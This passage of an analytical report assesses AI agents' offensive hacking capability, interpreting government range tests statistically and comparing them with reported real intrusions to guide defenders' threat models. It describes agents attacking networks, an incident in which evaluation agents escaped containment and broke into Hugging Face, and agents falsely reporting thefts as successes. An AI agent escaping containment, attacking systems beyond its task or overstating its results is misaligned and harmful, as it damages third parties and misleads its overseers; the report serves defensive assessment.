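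AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that it had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". That misjudgement is a reason not to assume that the next, harder network will stay unsolved for long.

### What ten or twelve runs can establish

A 95% interval is the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval is 7% to 65%. An agent with a true success rate of 7% would finish three or more of ten runs only about 3% of the time, and an agent with a true rate of 65% would finish three or fewer about as rarely.

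An agent that succeeds in 12 of 12 runs could still fail on about one attempt in four. If its true success rate were 74%, it would complete 12 runs in a row about 3% of the time, because 0.74^12 is about 0.03. AISI would need 72 successes without a failure to put the lower limit on the success rate at 95%, and nearly 370 to put it at 99%. At $168 a run, those tests would cost roughly $12,000 and $62,000.

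Small samples make comparisons between models even less certain. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished six runs of The Last Ones, and the original finished three. If both were equally good and finished nine of the 20 runs between them, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 37% of the time. These results alone therefore can't establish that the newer checkpoint is better, though it probably is, since it also finished Cooling Tower and the original didn't.

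Failures need the same caution. AISI ran several older models, including Claude Opus 4.5, only five times each with the full budget of 100 million tokens. None reached the end, but a model that fails five times out of five could still have a true success rate as high as 52%. Mythos Preview finished three runs and Opus 4.6 finished none, which is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better. Its higher average number of steps, 22 against 16, strengthens that evidence.

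The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy is much too large to be luck. Even if one model had failed all of just three attempts while another succeeded in 12 out of 12, the chance of such a complete split would be 1 in 455 if the two were equally able.

Margins of error also matter on narrow tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. In AISI's April post, Mythos Preview had scored 73%. Its two published scores differ by 4.4 points, more than the 2.8 points between the two models in the later comparison, so these results don't justify ranking one model above the other.

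Evaluators can allocate their runs to the tests where they reduce uncertainty most. The AI Security Institute has released a tool, optstop, that repeats a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough. If an agent finishes about 60% of its runs, it takes more than 90 runs to narrow the interval around that estimate to 10 percentage points either side. Those runs are expensive, but a government or a large AI company can afford them.

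Running an agent more times on one network, however, doesn't show how it would do on others. The interval from 74% to 100% covers only the chance variation between GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. Zero Energy is just one hardened network, and one success in one trial is compatible with the agent being able to break anywhere from 2.5% to 100% of such networks. A security lead would learn more from four runs on each of three different networks than from 12 runs on the same one.

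### The conditions of the Zero Energy test

AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI releases them with, so the result measures what the models can do. An ordinary customer who asked for the same attack might get a refusal or lose their account. Switching safeguards off is still the right way to measure capability, because otherwise an evaluator can't tell whether a model is unable to attack or is refusing to.

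The most important omission was a security team. Endpoint protection ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated or responded to alerts. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports AISI as saying that the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network. The NCSC considers such attacks likely to be detectable, but detection helps only if somebody responds in time. An attack that began at 6 p.m. would end before midnight at the speed of GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, or at about 9:30 the next morning at the median speed. A team that works office hours might miss it entirely, while a team on duty all night would have hours to respond.

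The agents also started from a better position than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router let them make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI described this as a position of "assumed compromise", a term for tests that begin as if the attacker had already got in (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

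This weakens the result, because the runs don't show that the models could have broken in from outside, and the network's internal barriers were weaker than designed. The next version will have stronger isolation and will test agents starting both outside and inside the network. Until AISI publishes those results, it remains unclear whether a complete route from outside exists.

But the networks of ordinary organisations probably contain more mistakes like this one. Specialists spent five months on the simulated network and the government's cyber defence agency reviewed its design, yet it still contained the misconfiguration. Ordinary organisations have less time and expertise, and an attacker who finds such a mistake will use it. The misconfiguration is therefore a good reason to doubt that the models defeated the network AISI meant to build, but not to think that they would do worse on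 a typical company's network.

AISI had also turned off virtualisation-based security in Windows because it worked badly in the simulation. This disabled Credential Guard, a feature that isolates stored login secrets from the rest of the operating system. The test's goal was to obtain an administrator's password hash, so this may have removed an obstacle. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. They therefore had more known flaws than the machines of an organisation that installs updates within days, but no more than those of one that takes months.

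The goal was narrow. An intruder with the main administrator's password hash is in a strong position, but the agents didn't have to find valuable documents, send them out of the network or keep their access for weeks, and real thefts require some of this work.

The effects of the network's size and layout are harder to judge. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services, which most organisations rely on to manage their accounts. It also had no real users and no old, forgotten machines. A real network gives an agent more to search through, but also employees to deceive and neglected systems to exploit.

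The lack of internet access also held the models back, because they couldn't look anything up during the test. AISI notes that a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results, and calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". It also reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. This is perhaps the most worrying part of the result, because an agent that can work out new techniques depends less on finding a familiar weakness.

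Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, discussed the same evidence in a companion post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he warned against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security reports that he considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided. That is a reasonable reading. The simulated network had no security team, which limits what the result shows about closely monitored networks but matters much less for companies without such a team.

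### Whether "hardened" means the same in each test

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on a hardened network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes attacks by the same model on software in real use. The model found a previously unknown flaw in a widely deployed open-source database system and built a working exploit for it. The latest version available at the time also had the flaw.

"Hardened" means different things for programs and networks. A hardened program has few security flaws, and those are difficult to exploit, while a hardened network has accounts, permissions and connections set up so that an intruder can make little use of them. An agent may be unable to break the best-protected programs and still take over a network by finding mistakes in how the administrators connected them. So a result on hardened software doesn't establish how an agent would do on a hardened network, or vice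 versa.

A common scale of difficulty would make such comparisons easier. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* proposes one for whole attack scenarios, because existing scores apply to single tasks and a full operation can take an expert weeks or months. The scale is an early version, and assessors can't yet use it to predict results on AISI's networks from scores on Irregular's scenarios.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the "Critical" level of the company's safety framework if it meets either of two conditions, both of which involve "hardened" targets. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new strategies for whole attacks against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy resembles the second condition,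 and Irregular's work on deployed software bears more on the first. Neither condition specifies which protections a hardened target must have or whether anyone must be monitoring it.

News reports make the term even less clear. Mathur describes Zero Energy as a simulation of a small, "weakly defended" company network with stronger controls, although AISI had used that description for The Last Ones. Readers could conclude from that article that the models had beaten an easy target, or from headlines about a "hardened" network that no organisation is safe. An assessor should check which protections were on, how old the software was, where the agent started and who could respond, rather than rely on either label.

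### Tests with active defenders

The most consequential misreading of these results is probably to treat an unmonitored test network as if it were a real one. AISI's early ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. RAND argues that tests should include active defenders, not only passive vulnerable systems, and AISI plans ranges with monitoring and real-time response.

Some experiments already include active defenders. In a set of 20, the developer of an AI attack system had its agents imitate five known hacking groups on two simulated networks, one modelled on a company and the other on a military installation. Both networks ran standard monitoring software and were defended by AI agents. Each of the ten attacks on the company network compromised between 2 and 12 machines, while the attacks on the military network failed.

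These experiments show that an AI defender doesn't guarantee protection, but they can't provide a success rate for a threat model, because each of the 20 combinations of five imitated groups, two defending models and two networks had only one run. An attack that takes over two machines may not have reached anything valuable, so "compromise" here is a weaker result than finishing The Last Ones or Zero Energy. Since the results differed between networks but not between defending models, the design of the military network may have mattered more than the agent that defended it.

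The Spanish company Alias Robotics makes a stronger claim for automated defence. Its marketing article, *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, states that attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55% when the company's automated defender closed ports (the numbered openings through which machines accept connections) and changed rules during the attack. It also reports complete prevention in several military configurations. The company stands to gain from favourable results, and the range is too wide to apply to another network unless the assessor knows which configuration produced which figure.

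No employees work on a simulated network, so a defender that closes connections can block too many without disrupting anyone's work. On a real network, the same defender might block the payroll system along with the attacker, and the owner might then make it less aggressive. A useful test of active defence would therefore measure the disruption to ordinary work, how often the attacking agent reached its goal, and how long the defenders took to notice and remove the agent.

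## Checking test results against real intrusions

Tests don't establish how well agents perform on networks that people use and defend. Between November 2025 and November 2026, AI companies, security firms and governments described several real intrusions in enough detail to compare. For each one, an assessor needs to know who ran the agent, which model it used, whose servers the model ran on, which stages the agent carried out alone, what the attacker gained, and who the source is for these claims.

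### Campaigns in which people checked the agent's work

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which used the hosted model Claude. The attackers breached "several" of their roughly 30 targets, according to Newsmax's *Foreign Spies Deploying AI in Cyberattacks* (2025), which relays a report by Axios. If "several" means three to six, their success rate was 10% to 20%, with people helping the AI.

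Newsmax announced an era of fully autonomous attacks, while The Blaze's *Unprecedented AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting sophisticated cyberattack* noted that the agents were not fully autonomous. Both articles rely on Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. This share can't be converted into a probability that an attack will succeed. For example, an agent that does nine out of ten steps but needs a person for the tenth can't finish the attack alone.

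The estimate itself is also doubtful, partly because it comes from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't check. Irregular describes the campaign as thousands of small, plausible security tasks. Scanning a network takes many more requests than deciding what to steal, so if Anthropic counted requests, the agent's share would be high even if people made every important decision. Anthropic's basic account is more believable than the percentage, because a company gains little by admitting that spies used its product for an attack.

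A campaign in Mexico soon afterwards is better documented. Trend Micro, a security company, reports that a group it tracks as SHADOW-AETHER-040 compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. An AI agent supported the attackers from first access to lateral movement, and in some cases they stole the data they wanted. Trend Micro matched leaked conversations against technical traces published in another report, so the account doesn't depend on a single company's records. But it describes an agent that supported people, and a success rate can't be calculated without knowing how many bodies the group attacked unsuccessfully.

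### Agents that worked alone

In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who had left an AI agent to carry out attacks on its own. The hacker used the Chinese model DeepSeek through its maker's hosted service, ran it in an open-source harness called Hermes Agent, and sent it instructions through a messaging app.

Unit 42 recovered the record of one session from May. The agent started with a known flaw in a program for building AI applications. It found 84 copies on the internet. Only one seemed vulnerable, and the attack on it failed because the owner hadn't turned on a setting the attack required. The agent then compared ten families of products and picked a workflow tool with about 647,000 installations, some 25,000 in China. It sampled about 100 of the Chinese ones, checked the versions of roughly 40, and found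 three that were out of date. Those attacks failed too, because the exploit needed a page that anyone could use without logging in.

Working by hand, the same hacker took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers.

Unit 42 nevertheless calls the workflow "a functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability". This overstates the result, because the agent chose and attacked its targets without help but never gained a foothold, so the later stages went untested. Unit 42 also says the agent did in minutes what would take hundreds of hours of manual target analysis, but the hacker's scanning scripts already automated much of that work.

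The failures don't show that the agent was incompetent, either. It failed on all four servers that looked vulnerable, but its true success rate on such servers could still be as high as 60%. Each attempt failed because of how the owner had configured the server, so retrying the same server would have been useless, but trying more servers might have worked. The agent's results also can't be fairly compared with the manual attacks, because the hacker used different flaws against different products.

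Nobody can calculate a success rate for either the manual or the autonomous attacks. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* attributes more than 460 targets to the manual attacks, but Unit 42 gives that number as the total for both methods. The hacker also deleted a list of further targets before Unit 42 could examine it.

A month later, press reports described an attack on Taiwan as the first fully autonomous attack on a government. According to TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* (2026), the Israeli security company Dream had found an online archive of 1,395 files from the operation. Dream concluded from the files that the attackers had compromised 85 government accounts and stolen more than 2,500 personnel records in four days. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI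 Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) adds that the agents mapped 21 government systems and changed tactics whenever something blocked them.

TechRadar seems to confuse models with agents when it attributes the attack to eight open-source AI models. It quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, who describes up to eight agents working at once and complains that Dream did not identify the model. The harnesses, Hermes and OpenClaw, were open-source, but that doesn't show whether the model was self-hosted, because the hacker in Unit 42's case also used Hermes and ran a hosted model in it.

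Hogue-Spears also objected that Dream published no technical traces that other defenders could search for on their own networks. He added that Dream claimed in its summary that the attackers had installed backdoors (hidden ways back into a system), but in its detailed account a login requirement stopped one. He found no previously unknown security flaw in the attack Dream described, only familiar mistakes such as exposed development systems and passwords built from employee numbers.

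He also noted that Dream had no confirmation from a victim. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack on 13 August, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026). SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports that the ministry's own monitoring had detected the activity in July. But Ynetnews reports that the ministry described a hybrid of manual work and help from AI agents, which contradicts the claim of full autonomy.

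The ministry's description is safer to use. The attackers' files may record an agent's actions well but omit what a person did elsewhere, and the ministry could also investigate the affected systems. Each side has an interest in its own version, since Dream sells AI-based defence and a government would rather not have been hacked by an AI agent.

### What an agent's design can establish

The security company Symantec captured the instructions of an even more ambitious agent in the summer of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that its makers meant it to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, using about 74 tools to find targets, exploit flaws, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency-mining software. They planned to run it on models hijacked from other people.

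Symantec caught the agent with a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts attacks so researchers can study them. The decoy did not run the agent's tools, so the capture shows what the makers intended but not whether any stage works. The decoy also received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, which indicates how often people and programs probe exposed AI services but not how many attackers have such an agent.

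Google's November 2026 case is more informative because its analysts found an agent in use. According to Help Net Security, the exposed server that held the exploit-writing agents was connected to several leading models as well as local ones, so the operator seems to have combined hosted and self-hosted models. Google did not name a group, but comments in a configuration file were in Russian, and the victims suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

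The agents in this case went further than the one in Unit 42's case, which downloaded exploits that other people had written. The server also held data stolen from victims, so somebody had broken into their systems. That person may have used the agents' exploits or older methods.

The exploits often did not work. On 21 October, the makers of PHP, a widely used programming language for websites, released patches for two flaws. Hundreds of broken exploits then appeared online, and defenders had to check each one.

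Google's investigators have also seen agents take over the later stages of an intrusion. In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker who had compromised an organisation's cloud systems used agents to scan for weaknesses and collect credentials (CyberInsider, 2026). The agents handled errors as they arose, without continuous human input. As in the other cases, Google's analysts found the agents' speed and independence remarkable but their techniques ordinary.

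Broad descriptions of attackers' AI use don't reliably show how autonomously the AI operates. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' use of generative models as "industrial-scale", six months before the group first reported discovery and exploitation without a person.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The strongest evidence that agents can complete a long chain of attack steps on a live system comes from an incident with no criminal operator. In July 2026, OpenAI's containment failed during a cybersecurity evaluation, and the agents it was running broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated the incident and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

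There is much less reason here than in the other cases to suspect that a person quietly did the hard parts, because nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack and the company had the agents' records. The account is also unusually well supported, with separate reports from the victim, the agents' operator and an outside investigator.

The breach is still one success, with no count of comparable failures, so it gives no completion rate. Few criminals could run hundreds of agents on a leading AI company's hardware. The breach shows that long attack chains can work outside simulations, but a security lead can't use it to estimate how likely an ordinary attacker is to complete one.

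### ARTEX and the counting of victims

Much of the reporting from autumn 2026 concerns ARTEX, an open-source harness for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Its developer published it in July. ARTEX doesn't include a model, so users connect one of their choice.

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued a public alert about ARTEX on 13 November. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), various attackers had used ARTEX since at least August, and some got from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The attacker-controlled copies that analysts examined most often used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models.

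The three-hour figure applies to only some of the successful intrusions, and it measures the time to privileged access, not to data theft. The alert lists techniques from every stage of an attack, but it combines many intrusions, so readers can't tell from the list whether any one agent ran the whole chain. According to one entry, endpoint protection blocked attempts to move to the servers that control a network's accounts.

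Victim counts need even more care. In October, attackers took control of a backup application made by ConnectWise, an American company whose software helps firms manage other firms' computers. Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. One copy of the FBI's alert says the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer accounts. The versions in Great Bend Post's *FBI warning* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) mention only attempted sign-ins.

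The weaker wording matches Microsoft's own. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes Microsoft as writing that the group tried to sign in to that many accounts, and notes that Microsoft did not say how many were compromised. The headline of Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026) says more than 2,250 companies were breached, but the article reports that Huntress, a security company, identified activity in nearly 1,000 company accounts and confirmed unauthorised entry in 162. The headline's figure is about 14 times the number of confirmed intrusions.

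Those 162 entries are 7% of the accounts the group tried and about 16% of the accounts in which Huntress identified activity. Neither figure measures an agent's chance of breaking into a company, because the customers had already given the backup application access to their systems, and whoever controlled its credentials could get into one customer after another. For the product rule, this is closer to one success with 162 victims than to 162 independent successes. The Vanguard USA also reports that Microsoft cautioned that a successful sign-in does not prove the attackers took any data.

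The ConnectWise case also suggests that detection may come too late to stop an attack. Between 10 and 14 October, Storm-0940's systems guessed passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations, and Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed logins. Few attacks are this noisy, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026), ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on 15 October and found the unauthorised access to its backup system on 17 October. An agent that needs only three hours may finish long before anyone connects the alerts and acts on them.

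Microsoft said that most of Storm-0940's targeting was unsuccessful, although the group gained lasting privileged access at many organisations (Greig, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, 2026). According to the security company CrowdStrike, another espionage group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine (iAfrica, *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, 2026). These figures imply a success rate of about 4%.

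But The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), which also cites CrowdStrike, reports that the same group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. The two articles may count different things, such as organisations and individual systems. An assessor who needs a rate for organisations should use the lower figure of "at least nine".

Criminals have also used ARTEX for money. An attacker who combined it with Anthropic's Claude Code exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people at three South Korean banks. In a separate case, iAfrica reports that South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The thieves reportedly took about 8.2 million records, mostly using ARTEX.

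CrowdStrike's attribution of the bank attacks is fairly weak. Phillips (2026) reports in *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* that the company judged, with moderate confidence, that the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker, because the prompts were in Chinese and ARTEX is a Chinese tool. The prompts are reasonable evidence of the attacker's language, but the tool is much weaker evidence because anyone could download it.

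The FBI also cites more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels that researchers found exposed on the internet in early November. These are installations, and some may belong to legitimate testers, so they should not be counted as attacks.

### Incidents that nobody has tied to AI

Attention to AI attacks can lead people to blame them for incidents without evidence. The FBI published its alert just as outages affected Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several banks. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking the outages to the tool, and technical faults explained several of them.

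For now, the count should also exclude the attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. People have asserted that the attackers used AI, but nobody has published a forensic finding to support this. An assessor can record the case as provisional but should not use it in any estimate.

The NCSC's November 2026 account is more useful for planning because it doesn't depend on one disputed incident. It describes a growing number of AI-assisted attacks that use known weaknesses. In the individual cases, too, attackers mostly relied on stolen passwords, unpatched software and careless configuration.

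### How the cases compare with the tests

| Case | Who ran the agent | Model and where it ran | What ran without a person | What succeeded | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, November 2025 | Group judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored | Claude, hosted | Most tactical work, with people checking results | Breaches at several of about 30 organisations | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek operator, July 2026 | One Chinese-speaking hacker | DeepSeek, hosted | Choice of targets and attempts at first access | Nothing by the agent; by hand, data from 3 organisations and commands on 11 servers | Unit 42 |
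| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, unintentionally | OpenAI's models, under its own control | The intrusion | Break-in at a live company | Hugging Face, OpenAI, METR |
| Taiwan, August 2026 | Unidentified; notes in Simplified Chinese | Not established | Everything, according to Dream; only part, according to the ministry | 85 accounts and over 2,500 records, according to Dream | Dream; the ministry confirms an attack |
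| Captured agent, October 2026 | Unidentified | Models hijacked from others | Nothing observed; built to run a whole attack | Nothing observed | Symantec |
| ConnectWise, October 2026 | Storm-0940 | ARTEX, which works with any model | Much of the scanning, sign-ins and follow-on activity | Entry to at least 162 customer accounts | Microsoft, Huntress |
| Exploit-writing agents, November 2026 | Unidentified; notes in Russian | Leading and local models | Finding flaws, writing and launching exploits | Data theft, by unknown means | Google |

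AISI's agents start with access to the network, whereas many real attempts fail before that point, as Unit 42's agent did. This helps explain why GPT-6.2 Astra completed its attack on a hardened simulated network in all 12 runs, while real attackers fail against most of their targets. Suppose an agent gets into 5% of the organisations it tries and finishes the attack in 60% of those. It succeeds against only 3% of its targets, but an operator who aims it at 200 organisations can expect six successes.

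AISI also tested different models from those used in the real intrusions. It tested OpenAI's strongest models with their safeguards off, whereas the attackers using ARTEX mostly chose cheap models that rarely refuse. A low success rate with DeepSeek's Flash models is therefore poor evidence of how well a stronger model would do against the same organisations.

The real intrusions partly support the test results. They confirm that agents can carry out several stages of an attack on live networks, and the Hugging Face breach confirms that agents can complete an intrusion without human direction. They don't provide a completion rate for unattended attacks, because no report gives both how many targets an agent tried alone and how many attacks it finished.

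### Which attacks come to light

Researchers learned of most of these cases because the operator was careless or used a monitored service. Unit 42 could study one hacker because the hacker's own agent had exposed the hacker's server to the internet. Google's analysts also found an exposed server, Dream found an online archive, and the evidence for the Mexican case comes from leaked conversations. Anthropic could observe GTG-1002 because the group used Anthropic's service, and the agent Symantec reported on had entered a decoy system.

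An operator who secures the server and runs the model privately avoids most of these routes to discovery, so the known cases can greatly overrepresent careless operators. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers discover half of all careless operations but only 1% of careful ones, and that they know of ten careless operations and one careful one. The best estimate is then 20 careless operations and 100 careful ones, which means careless operators would account for ten of the eleven known cases but only a sixth of all operations. Nobody knows the real discovery rates, so the total number of operations can't be estimated from the known cases.

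The same bias affects the apparent mix of models. The FBI's finding that DeepSeek dominates comes from copies of ARTEX that analysts could examine. Attackers who run models on private hardware are probably under-represented among these copies, so the scarcity of self-hosted models in the known cases is weak evidence that few attackers use them.

The bias's effect on success rates is less clear. Careless operators may also be worse attackers, which would make the known success rate too low. But victims investigate break-ins more often than failed attempts, and security companies have more reason to publicise a dramatic theft than an agent that achieved nothing, both of which would make the known rate too high.

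Investigations that start from the victim depend less on the operator's mistakes. Google's reports draw partly on the work of Mandiant, its team that investigates break-ins for the organisations affected. Such investigations still miss victims who never notice, and they often can't establish whether an agent was involved. Hogue-Spears pointed out that the Taiwan attack would look like a security scan in ordinary logs, and that only the sequence of actions across several systems would reveal it. A victim who never compared the logs from its separate systems could therefore confirm the theft without knowing whether an agent had carried it out.

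## Revising a threat model as agents become more reliable

No published case gives a completion rate for unattended attacks on real networks, so a security lead has to plan for a range of rates and expect the actual rate to rise. How much an increase matters depends first on what an attacker loses when an attempt fails.

### When failure is free and when it raises the alarm

In a mass attack, the attacker tries many organisations and doesn't care which of them fall. A failed attempt costs little more than the price of the run, so the attacker can think in totals:

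expected successes = number of attempts × completion rate

An agent that completes only 1% of its attacks still succeeds against about ten of every 1,000 organisations it targets, and an attacker who wants more victims can make more attempts. Unreliable agents therefore already belong in the threat model of any organisation with systems exposed to the internet. The completion rate used in this calculation has to cover the whole intrusion, including the initial break-in, which AISI's ranges leave out.

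An attacker who wants one particular organisation can't make up for a weak agent in this way if failed attempts alert the defenders. Suppose each failed attempt has a chance d of getting the attacker shut out for good, and that attempts are otherwise independent. An attacker who keeps trying with a completion rate of p then has this chance of eventually succeeding:

p / (p + d − p × d)

If every failure shuts the attacker out, d is 1 and the chance is simply p.

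| Completion rate | Expected successes, one try at each of 1,000 organisations | One target, 10% of failures shut the attacker out | One target, 50% of failures do | One target, every failure does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 100 | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 30% | 300 | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 60% | 600 | 94% | 75% | 60% |
| 90% | 900 | 99% | 95% | 90% |

If a defender goes from catching a tenth of failed attempts to catching half, the chance of an intrusion by an agent with a 10% completion rate falls from 53% to 18%. For an agent with a 60% completion rate, the chance falls only from 94% to 75%, because there are fewer failures to catch. Defenders who expect reliable agents therefore need to detect attacks while they are succeeding.

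The figures for repeated attempts are upper limits, because an agent that fails on an obstacle once will often fail on it every time. Failed attempts in a mass attack can also help other potential targets defend themselves. After CrowdStrike published the traces left by Vapor Panda's agents, even organisations the group had not yet attacked could search for them.

Vapor Panda's campaign also shows how much an estimate of p depends on what counts as success. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the lower of the two victim counts in the press, nine, covers organisations where CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active after breaking in. The higher count, about 140, includes intrusions that CrowdStrike could establish only with moderate confidence. The success rate of about 4% therefore applies to confirmed activity after a break-in, and the rate for break-ins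 of any kind could be as high as 70%. Neither rate applies to unattended agents, because a person directed the agents in Mandarin, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

### Labour and cost

If a person repairs each failed step and the agent then carries on, a 32-step attack needs 32 × (1 − step success rate) repairs on average. That is 3.2 repairs at a step success rate of 90% and 0.32 at 99%, so one operator can supervise ten times as many attacks at the higher rate. If each repair takes 15 minutes, an operator can handle about 10 attacks in an eight-hour day at 90% and 100 at 99%.

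This gain depends on the agent flagging the steps where it needs help. If the operator also has to spend a minute checking every step, an attack takes 80 minutes of human time at 90% reliability and about 37 minutes at 99%, so the same operator can supervise only about twice as many attacks. GTG-1002's operators had this problem when they had to check whether stolen credentials worked.

Some operators no longer check their agents' work. The security company Check Point found ten badly secured ARTEX servers and read their databases. According to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026), operators often set a goal and then did little more than ask about progress or change priorities. In one campaign, agents produced 400,791 messages across 292 objectives without further prompting.

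Higher reliability also lowers the cost per success. If every run costs an illustrative $85, whether or not it succeeds, a success costs about $850 at a completion rate of 10%, $283 at 30% and $142 at 60%. Most of the saving comes at low completion rates, since going from 60% to 100% would only lower the cost from $142 to $85.

The hard part of applying this to real campaigns is deciding what to count. Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) describes how two ARTEX systems spent about two weeks in October attacking ten services that distribute iPhone apps unofficially. Check Point put the cost of the models at $700 to $1,500. The agents took more than 300 app-signing certificates, which works out to no more than $5 each. Only three were usable, so each usable certificate cost between $233 and $500.

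In another campaign, the agents collected more than 190,000 sets of login details for a mobile game, of which about 6,000 probably still worked. The campaign with 292 objectives was meant to steal cryptocurrency but earned nothing. The agents reported 230 security findings, but according to IT-Online they sometimes mistook a successful response from a server for a successful theft. An estimate based on the agents' own reports would have greatly overstated what these campaigns achieved.

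Some attackers pay almost nothing for runs. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon's researchers found an operation that stole keys to AI services and used them to pay for its search for more keys. With a low completion rate, such a group loses time but almost no money, at least until the owners cancel the keys.

### Which attackers and targets to add

A threat model that lists only skilled groups is now incomplete. The FBI judged that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and small groups run several campaigns at once, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). CrowdStrike observed roughly 45 attacks by agents in September and 126 in October, with a few days left in the month. Some of that rise may reflect analysts learning what to look for.

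The security firm Infrawatch found ARTEX and similar harnesses installed on 8,105 machines, but the number of attackers remains unknown.

Agents supply some of the skills an attack needs better than others. In the cryptocurrency campaign, the agent found serious flaws and got into databases without its operator's help, but nobody made money from that access. An attacker still has to choose a worthwhile goal, notice when the agent is wrong and get paid. Higher completion rates will help least with getting paid, because laundering money and negotiating a ransom mostly require skills other than breaking into computers.

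As agents become more reliable, attacks on less valuable victims become profitable, so holding little of value gives an organisation less protection. An attack is profitable when the victim is worth more to the attacker than the cost per success. At $85 a run, that cost falls from $850 to $142 as the completion rate rises from 10% to 60%, which makes a victim worth $300 profitable to attack.

The FBI considers ARTEX particularly effective against systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals, staff tools and old services. Few attackers would have paid a person to examine all of these. A company that ranks its systems by how attractive they are to a human attacker may therefore leave the most likely entry points until last.

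The ways attackers get in have changed much less. In its report on the year to August 2026, the NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* lists these as exploiting public-facing applications, phishing, misusing valid accounts and exploiting remote services. An organisation that has already closed these routes doesn't need a new list of entry points just because the attacker is an agent, though it may have to close any remaining gaps sooner.

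### Speed, persistence and the chances to interrupt

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a person typing commands had typically managed up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. In the earlier example, an attack needs 640 actions, each with a 0.1% chance of alerting the defenders. The chance of at least one alert is 47% at either speed. But the attack takes a person 16 hours and an agent at ARTEX's rate about 26 minutes, if the agent directs all its commands at one network. A security team that needs an hour to act on an alert would usually have time to stop the person but could not stop the agent before it finished.

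A faster agent triggers the same number of alerts but leaves defenders less time to act on them. A more reliable agent also triggers fewer alerts, because it fails less often and so needs fewer actions. The FBI notes that ARTEX generates noisy traffic, but much of that noise comes from failed attempts, so an assessor shouldn't assume that future agents will be as noisy.

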